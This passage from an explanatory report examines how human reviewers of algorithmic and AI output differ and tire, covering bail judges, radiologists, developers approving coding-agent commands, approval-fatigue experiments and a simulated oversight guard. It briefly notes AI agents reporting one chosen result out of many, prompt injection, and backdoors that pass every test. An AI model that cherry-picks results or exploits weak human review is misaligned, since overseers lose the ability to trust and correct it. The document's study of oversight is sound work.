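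An organisation putting together a roster could not have identified the good reviewers from their CVs or override rates. Two judges who each overrode 18% of recommendations would have looked the same to a manager. Experience may have mattered so little because the judges seldom learned how their decisions turned out, since a released defendant who was arrested again generally came before someone else. If so, experience should matter more in jobs where reviewers hear about their mistakes, but the study did not test this.

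### How closely people follow a recommendation

People also differ in how readily they follow a machine's recommendations. In a brief on Kentucky and Virginia, the American Constitution Society (2018) reported "tremendous variation across judges" in how closely they followed risk-assessment tools. The tools recommended less incarceration for many defendants but had little effect on how many people the judges locked up. According to a research summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, the same judge can also follow recommendations more closely for some types of defendants than for others, which is a form of pattern noise.

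One reason may be that a recommendation changes who gets the blame. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) uses a change in Kentucky law to separate the effect of a recommendation from that of the prediction behind it. Before June 2011, a court officer could tell the judge whether an algorithm rated the defendant as low, moderate or high risk. The new law did not change the calculation, but it recommended that judges set no money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason as short as "flight risk".

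Across about 131,000 cases, the share of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants who got no money bail rose by about 15 percentage points from 31% after the law took effect. There was no such rise for high-risk defendants, for whom there was no new recommendation. Judges already had access to the risk levels, so the law should have changed nothing if recommendations matter only because they convey information. Part of the increase, however, could have come from judges who had ignored the risk levels until the law made them a compulsory part of the call. Albright estimates that judges had already been using them in about 80% of cases, and that the recommendation alone made lenient decisions 30–40% more common for defendants near the cut-off.

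Albright argues that the recommendation shielded judges from some of the blame if a released defendant committed a crime. "Some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature", Albright told McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*. The data fit this explanation but do not prove it, because they don't record what judges feared.

These are average effects, so they don't show how much judges differed in their responses. But if recommendations influence reviewers because they offer protection from blame, people with more to lose from a visible mistake should respond more strongly. A new employee might accept an AI system's verdict of "safe to merge" where a senior colleague would feel free to object. The verdict would then raise the new employee's threshold for objecting more than the senior colleague's, even though neither had learned anything new about the code. Responses can also depend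 on the case. In slides on an earlier version of the study, Albright reported that judges departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same algorithmic risk.

### Why experience matters in some studies and not in others

Radiology is more like checking AI output, because researchers can usually establish the right answer. Two well-known studies seem to conflict on whether experience helps.

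Yu and colleagues measured how AI help affected 140 radiologists, who estimated the probability of 15 conditions on chest X-rays. Without AI, a radiologist's average error ranged from about 6 to 14 points on a 100-point scale. AI's effect on that error ranged from a 1.3-point increase to a 1.4-point decrease. The effect varied much more on whether an X-ray was abnormal at all, ranging from 8.9 points worse to 5.6 points better.

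The researchers then tried to predict who would benefit, using years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools. The prediction failed, as the radiologists expected to gain more improved by 0.07 points on average and the others by 0.09. Yet when the researchers split the same radiologists by actual gain, the upper half improved by 0.47 points and the lower half got worse by 0.36. Skill without AI did not predict the gains either, once they measured it on separate cases. The AI's accuracy did matter, since radiologists did worse when its predictions were further from the truth.

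The other study is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the experiment with 27 radiologists that the European Data Protection Supervisor cites. Wrong suggestions from the AI misled readers at every level of experience, but misled the very experienced readers least. According to AuntMinnie's *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI*, inexperienced, moderately experienced and very experienced readers chose the right category on the standard scale of suspicion 80%, 81% and 82% of the time when the AI's suggestion was correct, and 20%, 25% and 46% of the time when it was wrong.

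Both results can be true because Yu and colleagues measured the overall effect of AI help, which combines cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong. Suppose an AI is right nine times in ten, and inexperienced readers working alone get 70% of cases right while very experienced ones get 75%. If they respond to the AI as the mammogram readers did, they will get about 74% and 79% right with its help. Each group gains nearly 4 percentage points, so experience doesn't predict who benefits, even though the experienced readers are more than twice as likely to be right when the AI is wrong. If the AI were right only seven times in ten, the inexperienced readers would lose about 8 points and the experienced ones about 4.

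The two studies also compared experience levels differently. Yu and colleagues divided their radiologists at six years of experience, whereas in the mammography experiment the large difference was between moderately and very experienced readers. That experiment had 27 readers in three groups, so one or two unusual readers could have noticeably shifted a group's average.

In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* (Goh, Du and colleagues, 2025), 17 radiologists in Singapore read the same 500 mammograms twice, first without AI and then, after a month's break, with it. Half of the women had cancer. The AI marked suspicious areas and gave each a risk score. Junior residents (doctors still training as radiologists) found 57% of the cancers without AI and 62% with it. Senior residents improved from 55% to 64%. Consultants, the fully qualified specialists,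 went from 69% to 71%, which could easily be chance.

The study does not report how often readers corrected the AI, but its counts of disagreements between readers and AI make it possible to work this out. The counts fit the other results only if they come from the session with AI help. In that case, all three groups' figures imply that the AI missed 51 of the 250 cancers and wrongly flagged 23 of the 250 women without cancer. The readers' catch rates for these two kinds of error were very different:

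| Readers | Found a cancer that the AI had missed | Cleared a woman whom the AI had wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 9 junior residents | 21% | 87% |
| 4 senior residents | 29% | 89% |
| 4 consultants | 32% | 86% |

Nearly all readers were good at catching the AI's false alarms, regardless of experience. More experienced readers were somewhat better at catching cancers the AI had missed, but even consultants overlooked two in three. Some of these cancers were probably hard to see, so automation bias does not fully explain the low detection rates. The reason may not matter much to an organisation that relies on people to notice when an AI system wrongly reports that all is well. Replacing junior readers with consultants would have helped, but most of these errors would still have gone uncaught.

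### When AI help makes reviewers agree more

AI help could also make reviewers differ less from one another, since everyone receives the same advice. The Singapore study modestly supports this. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, rose from 0.54 to 0.60 among junior residents, from 0.59 to 0.62 among senior residents and from 0.66 to 0.71 among consultants. Goh and colleagues present this as an improvement in agreement, although none of the three rises was statistically significant on its own (p = 0.08, 0.48 and 0.07). Agreement rose in all three groups, so the effect may well be real. But every reader used the AI in the second session, after seeing the images once already, so practice could account for some of the change.

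Kappa rises whether readers become more accurate or copy the AI, mistakes included, and the Singapore figures show how this could mislead. If the AI missed 51 cancers and wrongly flagged 23 women, it was right about 85% of the time. With AI help, the consultants were right 84% of the time and the residents somewhat less. So if all 17 readers had copied the AI, their agreement would have been perfect and their average accuracy slightly higher than the consultants'. They would have caught none of the AI's mistakes, but a hospital that tracked only agreement and accuracy would have recorded an improvement.

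A reader who defers to the AI will usually do better on average. When junior residents and the AI disagreed, the AI was right about two-thirds of the time, and even against consultants it was right slightly more often than not. But if the reader's job is to catch the AI's errors, the organisation has to look separately at how each reader did in the cases where the AI was wrong. The Singapore figures are group averages, and a group of four consultants with a catch rate of 32% could include one who finds most of the missed cancers and three who find few.

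### Experts who review analyses by AI agents

Recent studies of AI agents suggest that reviewers can differ even more when a task has no agreed answer. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) gave AI agents real datasets and questions on which researchers disagree, such as whether immigration reduces support for the welfare state. The instructions gave each agent a prior belief on one side but did not ask for a particular result. Each agent tried 100 statistical models and chose one to report. Agents with opposite beliefs tended to report different, often opposing, conclusions from the same data.

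Reviewers with PhD-level training in statistics or a related field then judged 40 of these analyses. Three reviewers, who did not know that an AI had produced the work, decided whether each analysis contained an error serious enough that nobody should trust the result. On average, a reviewer passed 69% of the analyses, and a majority of the three passed 78%. Agreement between reviewers was only 0.30 on Gwet's AC1, an alternative to kappa that is less sensitive to how common each verdict is and equals 1 when agreement is perfect.

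An AC1 of 0.30 corresponds to agreement of roughly 60%, which is close to what reviewers would achieve if they decided at random. If three people each passed 69% of analyses without reading them, any two would agree 57% of the time, and the majority would pass 77%. The actual majority passed 78%. With only 40 analyses, this falls well short of proving that the verdicts contained no information, but whether a given analysis passed clearly depended a great deal on who reviewed it.

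It is hard to say which reviewers were right, because Miao and colleagues had no answer key. The reviewers may have noticed different problems, or they may have noticed the same ones and disagreed about which were serious. Miao and colleagues argue that most of the analyses were defensible and that the real problem was how the agents picked one result out of many. Even more skilled reviewers could not have caught this, because they would have seen only a summary of the chosen analysis and not the 99 alternatives. Fuller records might have solved the problem.

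### How developers check coding agents

Differences in what reviewers look at may matter as much as differences in skill. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 software developers who regularly used AI coding agents for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). One of them said, "I read every single line. I approve every single line." Another checked the agent's plan and the end result but ignored the steps in between. A third preferred to read test results because that was quicker than reading the code, and a fourth skimmed the list of functions for any that looked unnecessary.

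Some developers spent a long time configuring the agent and listing actions it must never take, while others kept the default settings. Hardly anyone watched an agent while it worked. Some developers approved code they could not judge well. One read every line of a feature written in Go, a programming language the developer had not known a month earlier, and then released it. "I'm not a judge of Go, but it works," the developer said.

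Reviewers with these habits would probably catch different errors at different rates. Someone who relies on tests should catch code that breaks an existing feature but could easily miss a backdoor that leaves every test passing. Someone who checks the plan will miss anything the agent does that the plan doesn't mention. Someone who reads line by line has a chance of catching both, at least in a familiar language. Dhanorkar and colleagues did not measure catch rates, so the size of these differences is unknown. The study relies on what its 17 interviewees said they did, and 12 of them worked for the same company as the researchers.

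Some of the variation came from the work rather than the person. Developers said they were much stricter with code that had to fit into an existing product than with a prototype. One was happy to let an agent "run wild" on a demonstration. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and the participants mostly gave their agents small tasks. Longer tasks produce more code to read and more temptation to skim.

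An approval log would show almost none of these differences, because it records a name and a time for each change whether the reviewer read every line or only saw that the tests had passed. To find out how much its review depends on who is on duty, a software team would have to ask its reviewers what they look at, then plant errors that reviewers with each habit are likely to miss.

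## What repeated approvals do to a reviewer

Coding agents stop to ask for permission many times a day, and a developer who reads the first request carefully may not read the fiftieth. This decline in attention after many requests to approve routine actions is called approval fatigue. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that people who use agents have to do their own work and oversee the agent at the same time. Each request interrupts that work, and clicking "approve" is the quickest way back to it.

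### Anthropic's experiment of August 2026

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask most users for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for many subscribers, so an automated check now reviews each action instead of the user. The announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), included the largest published experiment on how well people handle approval requests.

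A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the dangerous command did no harm.

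Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command, a catch rate of 13.6% (95% confidence interval: about 12% to 16%). Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands, though it missed a few that people caught. The testers' catch rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed level.

The low starting point matters more than the decline. Even early in a session, testers approved about five in six dangerous commands. If all testers had done as well as those tested early, about 179 would have refused instead of 143. The decline therefore accounts for only about 36 of the 910 misses, or 4%.

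### How far the result carries over to real work

The testers worked on code that was not theirs, in an environment built for the study. A developer whose own database is at risk has more reason to read a request, and knows the project well enough to notice a command that doesn't belong. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful, and the planted command was clearly dangerous, while a harmful command in real work may look ordinary. Some of these differences lower the catch rate and others raise it, so 13.6% is a poor estimate of how often a maintainer would catch a harmful command on a normal day.

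Anthropic also sells the product that came out ahead. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that people cannot safely approve an endless series of actions, but he wants more independent confirmation of the company's security claims. His main worry is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads.

The fall from 17% to 5% is less certain than the overall rate, because Anthropic does not say how the vendor chose where to plant the command. If the position was not random, the testers who met the command late may have differed from those who met it early. Suppose half the testers are careful and refuse 29% of dangerous commands, while the other half rush and refuse 5%. If both groups met the command early, they would refuse 17% overall. If only the rushers got through 50 requests before the command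 appeared, the late rate would be 5% without anyone's attention having declined.

Anthropic does not give the sizes of the early and late groups either. The late group probably had no more than about 300 people, since a larger one would have pulled the overall rate below 13.6%. If it had only 60, its 5% rate would represent three people, with a confidence interval from about 1% to 14%.

Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the result could mean that about a seventh of people always catch such commands, or that everyone has about a one-in-seven chance of catching each one. Either would produce roughly 143 refusals. A second planted command would distinguish the two explanations. About 143 testers would catch both commands if the same people always succeed, but only about 19 would if everyone has a 13.6% chance each time. If the command's position was random, the fall to 5% already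 rules out the idea that the same people always succeed. It implies that at least 12 of every 17 people who would catch the command early would miss it late.

If lasting differences between reviewers explain most of the result, an organisation could use planted tests to find the good ones and give them the risky work. If everyone is equally unreliable, choosing different people would not help. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* allows for large differences between reviewers. It acknowledges that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reads every request, and that auto mode should not replace careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

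### Approvals in everyday use

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests (93% in an earlier post) and takes this as a sign that many users click without reading. But a high approval rate is weak evidence of carelessness, because most commands are harmless. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of all commands.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents to them, so the same users evidently do read and object in some circumstances. A plan gives them more to object to, since they may reject a safe plan over its design. But a plan also describes a whole piece of work, while a permission request shows a single command from the middle of it.

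Many users have changed their settings to see fewer requests. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. About 5% allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which Anthropic considers practically the same. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off. The user's catch rate for commands that these settings let through is zero, however carefully they review the requests they still see.

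Such settings have contributed to damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents harming users' files and finds that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, in some cases to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request contained too little information (a few reports fall into both groups). For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. Some misses that seem to result from fatigue may therefore come from requests that even a fresh reviewer could not judge. This explanation is less convincing for the Anthropic experiment, where the danger was clear from the command itself.

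Being careful in one part of the job does not guarantee care in another. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one kind of agent action without close review. Among the other developers, 67% did, a difference that could easily be chance. An organisation that picks its most careful code reviewer to approve an agent's actions may therefore find that this person does not review the actions as carefully.

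Developers who knew about the risks were not more careful when approving actions either. Of those who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. This is probably because people who give agents more freedom also see more go wrong, rather than because learning about incidents makes them careless.

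Developers who inspected diffs, which show what a change adds and removes, were less likely to approve four of the seven kinds of action without close review, including destructive commands. All of these findings rest on developers' own reports, and developers may differ in what they count as close review.

Frequent approval is also a poor guide to what a user wants. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that it may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver instead of growing trust. A tool that treated a long run of approvals as standing permission could stop asking about actions the user had approved only out of fatigue.

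### Why the catch rate might fall

The oldest explanation is what psychologists call the vigilance decrement, a drop in performance during a long watch. During the Second World War, radar operators searching for submarines detected fewer of them after about 30 minutes, and those searching for aircraft began to miss more after about 45. The psychologist Norman Mackworth then had Royal Air Force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report whenever it jumped two positions instead of one. Their performance dropped after half an hour. According to *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024), the decrement is largest when events come quickly or when the observer has to compare each one with a remembered standard. An observer who looks away can miss a radar blip or a clock jump, whereas a permission request stays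 on the screen until the user answers it.

People also miss more targets when targets are rare, even if they aren't tired. The multiple-decision model, which Wolfe and colleagues proposed for visual search, attributes this to searchers giving up on each item sooner and needing stronger evidence before they report a target. In the model, their ability to tell targets from non-targets doesn't change.

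Raising the threshold in this way can be rational. For the earlier reviewer with d′ = 2, the best threshold was 1 when 2% of outputs were bad. If only 0.1% are bad and mistakes are as serious as before, the best threshold rises to about 2.5 and the catch rate falls from 84% to 31%. A user who has seen 50 harmless requests in a row may have concluded that dangerous ones are rare.

A third possibility is habit. A request appears, the user clicks "approve", and the work continues. After enough repetitions, the user may click before reading the request. Habit could explain why people approve nearly all commands but reject many plans, since a plan looks different and calls for a different response.

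These explanations make different predictions about two obvious remedies:

| Explanation | What a break should do | What fewer requests should do |
|---|---|---|
| Attention declines with time on the task | Restore much of the catch rate | Help if the pace slows or the session gets shorter |
| Dangerous commands are rare | Little, since they are just as rare afterwards | Help only if harmless requests are the ones to go |
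| Approval has become a habit | Little, since a habit lasts longer than a coffee break | Help gradually, as the habit weakens |

Anthropic's experiment cannot show which explanation is right, because the number of requests, the time on the task and the experience of seeing nothing dangerous all increase together. A good test of the first explanation would be to give a random half of the testers a break after the fiftieth request, then show everyone the dangerous command.

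The testers' false-alarm rate would help too, but Anthropic does not report it. Suppose they refused 3% of harmless commands early in a session, the same share of requests that real users refuse. With a catch rate of 17%, that gives a d′ of about 0.9. If only their threshold then rose, as the rare-target explanation predicts, the false-alarm rate would fall to about 0.5% when the catch rate fell to 5%. If the false-alarm rate instead stayed at 3% while the catch rate fell to 5%, d′ would fall to about 0.2, meaning the testers could barely tell dangerous commands from harmless ones.

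### What happened when breast-screening readers worked for longer

Breast screening offers a much larger test of whether long runs of similar decisions lower the catch rate. In England, two specialists examine each woman's mammograms, usually in batches of about 35 women. If attention declines through a batch and both specialists read in the same order, both are least attentive for the women at the end. Having one of them read the batch in reverse should help, because they would be most attentive for different women.

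Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Using the Same vs Different Order for Second Readings*, tested whether reading order affects cancer detection. Their randomised trial covered 1,194,147 women and 360 readers at 46 screening centres. A computer randomly assigned each batch to be read by its two readers in the same order or in opposite orders. The readers found cancer in 0.88% of women with opposite orders and 0.87% with the same order, a difference well within what chance would produce. They disagreed about as often in both groups.

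Batches of this size take only 20 to 30 minutes, so the trial alone could not rule out a later decline. The 2024 analysis by Taylor-Phillips and colleagues therefore used the same data to follow readers through up to 200 women without a break of 20 minutes or more, which took most readers over two hours. It also counted cancers that came to light within three years of screening, so it could measure misses. The share of cancers that readers caught did not fall. Readers sped up from about 74 seconds per woman to 55, and the share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.7% to 3.2%, almost entirely because they raised fewer false alarms.

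A rising threshold for recall explains the pattern better than failing attention does. Early in a session, readers recalled many women with only minimal signs of cancer, so they could later recall fewer without missing many cancers. After a break, especially a night away from the work, they began by recalling more women again but didn't find a larger share of the cancers.

A similar change might do more harm elsewhere. The 2024 paper describes an observational study of 148 radiologists in Norway, in which false alarms fell by 19% over the first 100 cases and cancers found fell by 5%. A permission reviewer who already refuses very little has even fewer weak objections to give up. Even so, if we again suppose that Anthropic's testers refused 3% of harmless commands at the start, a change in threshold as large as the English recall figures imply would take them only from 17% to about 13%. Something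 else would have to explain the rest of the fall to 5%, such as habit, loss of attention or a difference between the early and late groups.

The English readers also had advantages that most people who approve an agent's commands lack. Each read at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year and received regular feedback about missed cancers. They chose their own pace and breaks, and reading was their task rather than an interruption to other work. Pace seems especially important. In a small airport study that the 2024 paper also describes, baggage screeners' performance declined over time only when the images came at a high rate.

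Laboratory results look worse. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* (Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues, 2014) re-analysed six radiology experiments, and the 2024 paper cites it as a case where detection did decline. People in an experiment know that no patient depends on them. Anthropic's testers were in much the same position, which is a reason to expect a smaller decline among developers working on their own projects.

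### The dispute over decision fatigue

According to a broader theory, making decisions is tiring and pushes people towards whatever choice is easiest. That is "yes" for someone who approves an agent's actions, but "no" for a parole judge, because denying parole keeps the prisoner in prison.

The best-known evidence comes from a study of parole rulings, *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (2011), by Shai Danziger and two colleagues. It divided experienced judges' working days into three sessions separated by two food breaks. The share of rulings in the prisoner's favour fell from about 65% to nearly zero within each session, then returned to about 65% after the break. If tiredness caused this, the same prisoner's chances would have depended heavily on the time of the hearing.

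Other researchers soon argued that the effect was probably too large to be true. The comparison is fair only if the order of cases is unrelated to their merits. If weaker cases tended to come last before a break, the rulings would follow the same pattern even if the judge never tired. National Geographic's *Justice is served, but more so after lunch* explains that the lowest points are also based on few cases because sessions varied in length. *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that an unpublished replication found a weaker effect and that later studies of judges have had mixed results.

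Andersson and colleagues then ran a better-controlled test with data from 174 nurses who rated how urgently callers needed care in 231,076 calls to a Swedish telephone service. The researchers registered their predictions and methods before they saw the data, so they could not look for a pattern afterwards and attribute it to fatigue. They expected tired nurses to rate calls as more urgent and to default to the rating they most often gave that type of patient.

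Their main comparison used the early afternoon, when two shifts overlap. Nurses on the morning shift had worked for about six and a half hours and taken about 26 calls, while those on the afternoon shift had worked for just over half an hour and taken about four. The system gave both groups calls from the same queue in an essentially random order. The two groups' ratings hardly differed. Nurses' decisions before and after a break also didn't differ in the predicted direction. In all four main tests, the data were at least 22 times more likely if fatigue had no effect than if it had the effect the researchers predicted.

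A cruder analysis of the same data would have made a convincing case for fatigue. Nurses gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at around eight in the morning and 21.1% at around midnight. Andersson and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to who calls and which clinics are open. If reviewers reject fewer AI outputs in the evening, an organisation should check whether those outputs differ from the daytime ones before it blames the reviewers.

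The Swedish study recorded which ratings the nurses gave but not whether those ratings were right, which limits what it can show about catch rates. If tired nurses made more mistakes in both directions, the average ratings might not have changed. The nurses also had a decision-support system and spoke to a new person every few minutes, which may have kept them more alert than a series of near-identical requests would.

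Some studies do find a decline. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* covers 23 articles. One analyzed 605,835 earnings forecasts and found that financial analysts were less accurate after issuing many forecasts in a day. In *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment* (2020), Maria Ibanez and Michael Toffel found that food-safety inspectors cited fewer violations as the working day went on. The drop was larger when an inspection might keep them past their usual finishing time.

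That last detail suggests that tiredness is only part of the reason. An inspector who wants to go home may look less closely, or may see a violation and decide not to write it up. Inspectors also cited more violations after visiting a place with poor compliance, much as the weaker bail judges became stricter after a violent case. Food inspectors, like people checking AI, finish fastest when they find nothing. That incentive does not always reduce detection, since the English mammogram readers had a similar one and still caught as many cancers.

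### Turan's model of a reviewer with limited capacity

If reviewers do become less reliable as requests accumulate, asking them to check everything can make a system less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, shows this with a simulation. An automated guard gives each action that an agent proposes a risk score, sends the riskier ones to a reviewer and lets the rest run. The reviewer's reliability, r, is the chance of catching a dangerous action, and it depends on the number of reviews so far, ℓ:

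r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

The reviewer catches everything in the first C reviews, where C is the reviewer's capacity. Each further review lowers reliability by 0.02 (the slope), down to a minimum of 0.2. With C = 25, reliability is 1 − 0.02 × 25 = 0.5 at the 50th review and reaches the minimum at the 65th.

Turan ran the simulation on 125 actions, of which 83 counted as dangerous, and varied how many the guard sent to the reviewer:

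| Capacity C | Safest share to send | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if the guard sends everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25, sending the reviewer all 125 actions lets about 47 dangerous ones through, while sending 80 lets about 35 through, because harmless requests use up the reviewer's attention just as dangerous ones do. The reviewer's average reliability is about 48% over 125 reviews, with nearly half of them done at minimum reliability, and about 65% over 80 reviews. The drawback of the shorter queue is that some dangerous actions never reach the reviewer. If the dangerous actions are spread evenly through the queue, the shorter queue is safer as long as the guard lets fewer than about a quarter of them run.

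This result follows from the assumed formula and is not evidence that people behave this way. Turan had three AI personas (one cautious, one pragmatic and one focused on compliance) label the actions in place of people, and they agreed only moderately about which were risky. Only the formula represents fatigue. Turan says a study of real reviewers would have to establish how reliability declines. If reliability stayed level, as it did for the English mammogram readers over 200 cases, the safest policy in the simulation would be to send every action for review.

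The model also assumes that a fresh reviewer is perfect. Suppose instead that reviewers resemble Anthropic's testers, catching 17% of dangerous actions in the first 50 reviews and 5% after that. If the guard sends all 125 actions, the reviewers will catch about 10% of the dangerous ones. If it sends 80 and wrongly lets a tenth of the dangerous ones run, they will catch about 11%. A shorter queue helps these reviewers very little unless it also changes how they read each request, for instance because dangerous requests are less rare or because each request shows what the command would do.

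## Checking at night and at the end of long shifts

An AI system that runs around the clock needs reviewers at four in the morning. Two biological processes make reviewing difficult at that hour, even when the queue is short.

### The body clock and the time since last sleep

The body clock is a small brain region that sends a signal promoting wakefulness. According to *Postoperative cognitive dysfunction*, the signal grows stronger through the day, peaks shortly before bedtime and disappears at night. The other process is pressure for sleep, which builds while a person is awake and falls only during sleep. One cause is adenosine, a by-product of the brain's energy use that accumulates during the day and inhibits the circuits that keep people alert.

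Sleep researchers call this the two-process model, and it is more than four decades old (Borbély, 2022, *The two‐process model of sleep regulation*). *Human data at odds and in confirmation of the two-process model* (Dijk, 2026) reviews human experiments that support some of the model's assumptions and conflict with others.

During the day the clock's signal strengthens as the pressure for sleep builds, so the two processes roughly cancel out and performance stays about level for 16 hours after waking. At night the signal is gone but the pressure keeps building, so sleepiness rises steeply. *Human brain patterns underlying vigilant attention* adds that people who stay awake into the next day partly recover, probably because the clock starts to promote wakefulness again. A reviewer who has been up all night may therefore do better at 10 a.m. than at 5 a.m., despite having been awake longer.

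Suppose a reviewer gets up at 7 a.m. and works from 7 p.m. to 7 a.m. By 5 a.m. this person has been awake for 22 hours, and the body clock does little to keep people alert at that hour. A colleague who slept until 5 p.m. has been awake for only 12 hours, but sleeping before the shift doesn't remove the effect of the body clock.

Both reviewers have also been checking for ten hours by then, so any decline from the work itself adds to these effects. *Working around the Clock* reports that day workers usually stay near their best through the workday, while night workers get steadily worse through the night. People differ in how strongly each process affects them, so reviewers who perform alike at noon may not do so at 5 a.m.

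### Radiologists' errors by day and by night

Reading scans overnight resembles checking AI output, because radiologists look for rare problems in mostly similar material. In *Radiologists Make More Errors Interpreting Off-Hours Body CT Studies during Overnight Assignments* (2020), Patel, Pizzitola and colleagues examined 10,090 scans of the abdomen and pelvis that 32 radiologists at the Mayo Clinic in Arizona had read outside normal hours. These radiologists had finished their basic training and were specialising. A senior radiologist reviewed every scan within ten hours, and the researchers counted a disagreement as an error if it affected the patient's care.

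The readers made errors on 2.0% of scans by day and 3.0% at night. Yee (2020), in *CT interpretation errors more common after hours*, gives the rates for each half of the shift:

| Shift | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Day (from 7 a.m.) | 1.1% | 2.6% |
| Night (from 6 p.m.) | 2.5% | 3.7% |

Checking was worse in the second half of a shift than in the first, by 1.5 points in the day and 1.2 at night, although the daytime difference was not statistically significant. It was also worse on the night shift than on the day shift, by 1.4 points in the first half and 1.1 in the second. Being late in a shift seems to have mattered about as much as working at night, and both applied in the hours after midnight.

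A 3% error rate can understate how often readers miss important findings, because many scans contain none. If one scan in five contained an important finding and every error was a miss, the readers would have caught 90% of these findings by day and 85% at night. Their catch rate would have ranged from about 95% in the first half of a day shift to about 82% after midnight.

Of the 32 readers, 22 had a higher error rate at night. Each reader saw only about 69 daytime scans on average and made one or two errors on them, so luck largely determined which readers did worse at night. The other ten don't necessarily cope well with night work.

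In a much larger study, *Effect of shift schedule and volume on interpretive accuracy*, Hanna and colleagues (2018) tracked errors by how long the radiologist had been working. They analysed 2,922,377 examinations at a company whose radiologists read scans remotely, and found 4,294 major errors (0.15%). The errors came nine hours into the shift on average and peaked between the tenth and twelfth hours. If the radiologists had worked ten-hour shifts at an even pace and with constant accuracy, the average error would have come about five hours in. Part of the difference could be due to radiologists reading more scans late in the shift. The study counts hours from the start of a shift, which could be at any time of day, so it provides no direct evidence about the body clock.

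Hanna and colleagues also linked errors to busy shifts. The average shift had 68 examinations, while shifts with a major error had 119. That seems a strong warning against overwork, but a shift with twice as many examinations has twice as many chances to go wrong. If every examination carried the same small risk, the average size of a shift with an error would be:

mean + variance / mean = 67.6 + 60.24² / 67.6 ≈ 121

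That is almost exactly what the researchers observed, so their volume figures give no reason to think that radiologists were less accurate per scan on busy shifts. A manager who notices that most missed AI errors happened on busy days could make the same mistake by concluding that reviewers were less accurate on those days, when they may only have had more outputs to check.

### The hour, the cases and the people on duty

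A difference between day and night can come from the reviewer's state, the cases that arrive at night, or the people who work then. The same people worked both shifts in the Mayo Clinic study, which largely rules out the last explanation, but the study controls less well for differences in cases. Fischer (2020) points out that all its daytime scans came from weekends and holidays, while its night scans came from every day of the week, and patients who need a scan at 3 a.m. may be harder to diagnose.

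Heavy workloads and lack of rest are less likely explanations for the errors at night. *The Off-Hours Effect in Radiology* (Patient Safety Solutions, 2020) reports that the readers had less work at night, at least 11 hours off before each shift and no more than five such shifts in a row. They still made more errors, which fits the two-process model because rest does not reset the body clock. But the paper also suggests that readers may rush at the end of a shift to clear their work or prepare to hand over. Food inspectors similarly cite fewer violations when they might finish late.

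An experiment can hold the difficulty of the cases roughly constant. AuntMinnie's *Night shifts take a toll on radiologist performance* describes one in which radiologists read sets of 20 bone X-rays, once after an overnight shift and once when they were not tired. They did worse when tired, even though they took longer over each image. Patient Safety Solutions adds that they took 34% longer to first look at a fracture when tired. A manager who looks for tired reviewers by checking for suspiciously quick approvals could therefore miss them. Because the radiologists were tested after the night shift, the experiment shows the effect of a night's work and lost sleep rather than the effect of the time of day.

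The largest comparison by time of day suggests that difficulty matters. Zhou, Hanna and colleagues (2023), in *Daytime, evening, and overnight*, compared preliminary and final reports on 5.9 million examinations. For advanced examinations, such as MRI, the share with a major discrepancy was 0.15% by day, 0.20% in the evening and 0.23% overnight. For common ones, including ordinary CT, it was 0.13% by day and 0.14% overnight. (The relative risk of 0.57 that the study gives for common examinations doesn't follow from those rates, which imply about 0.93.)

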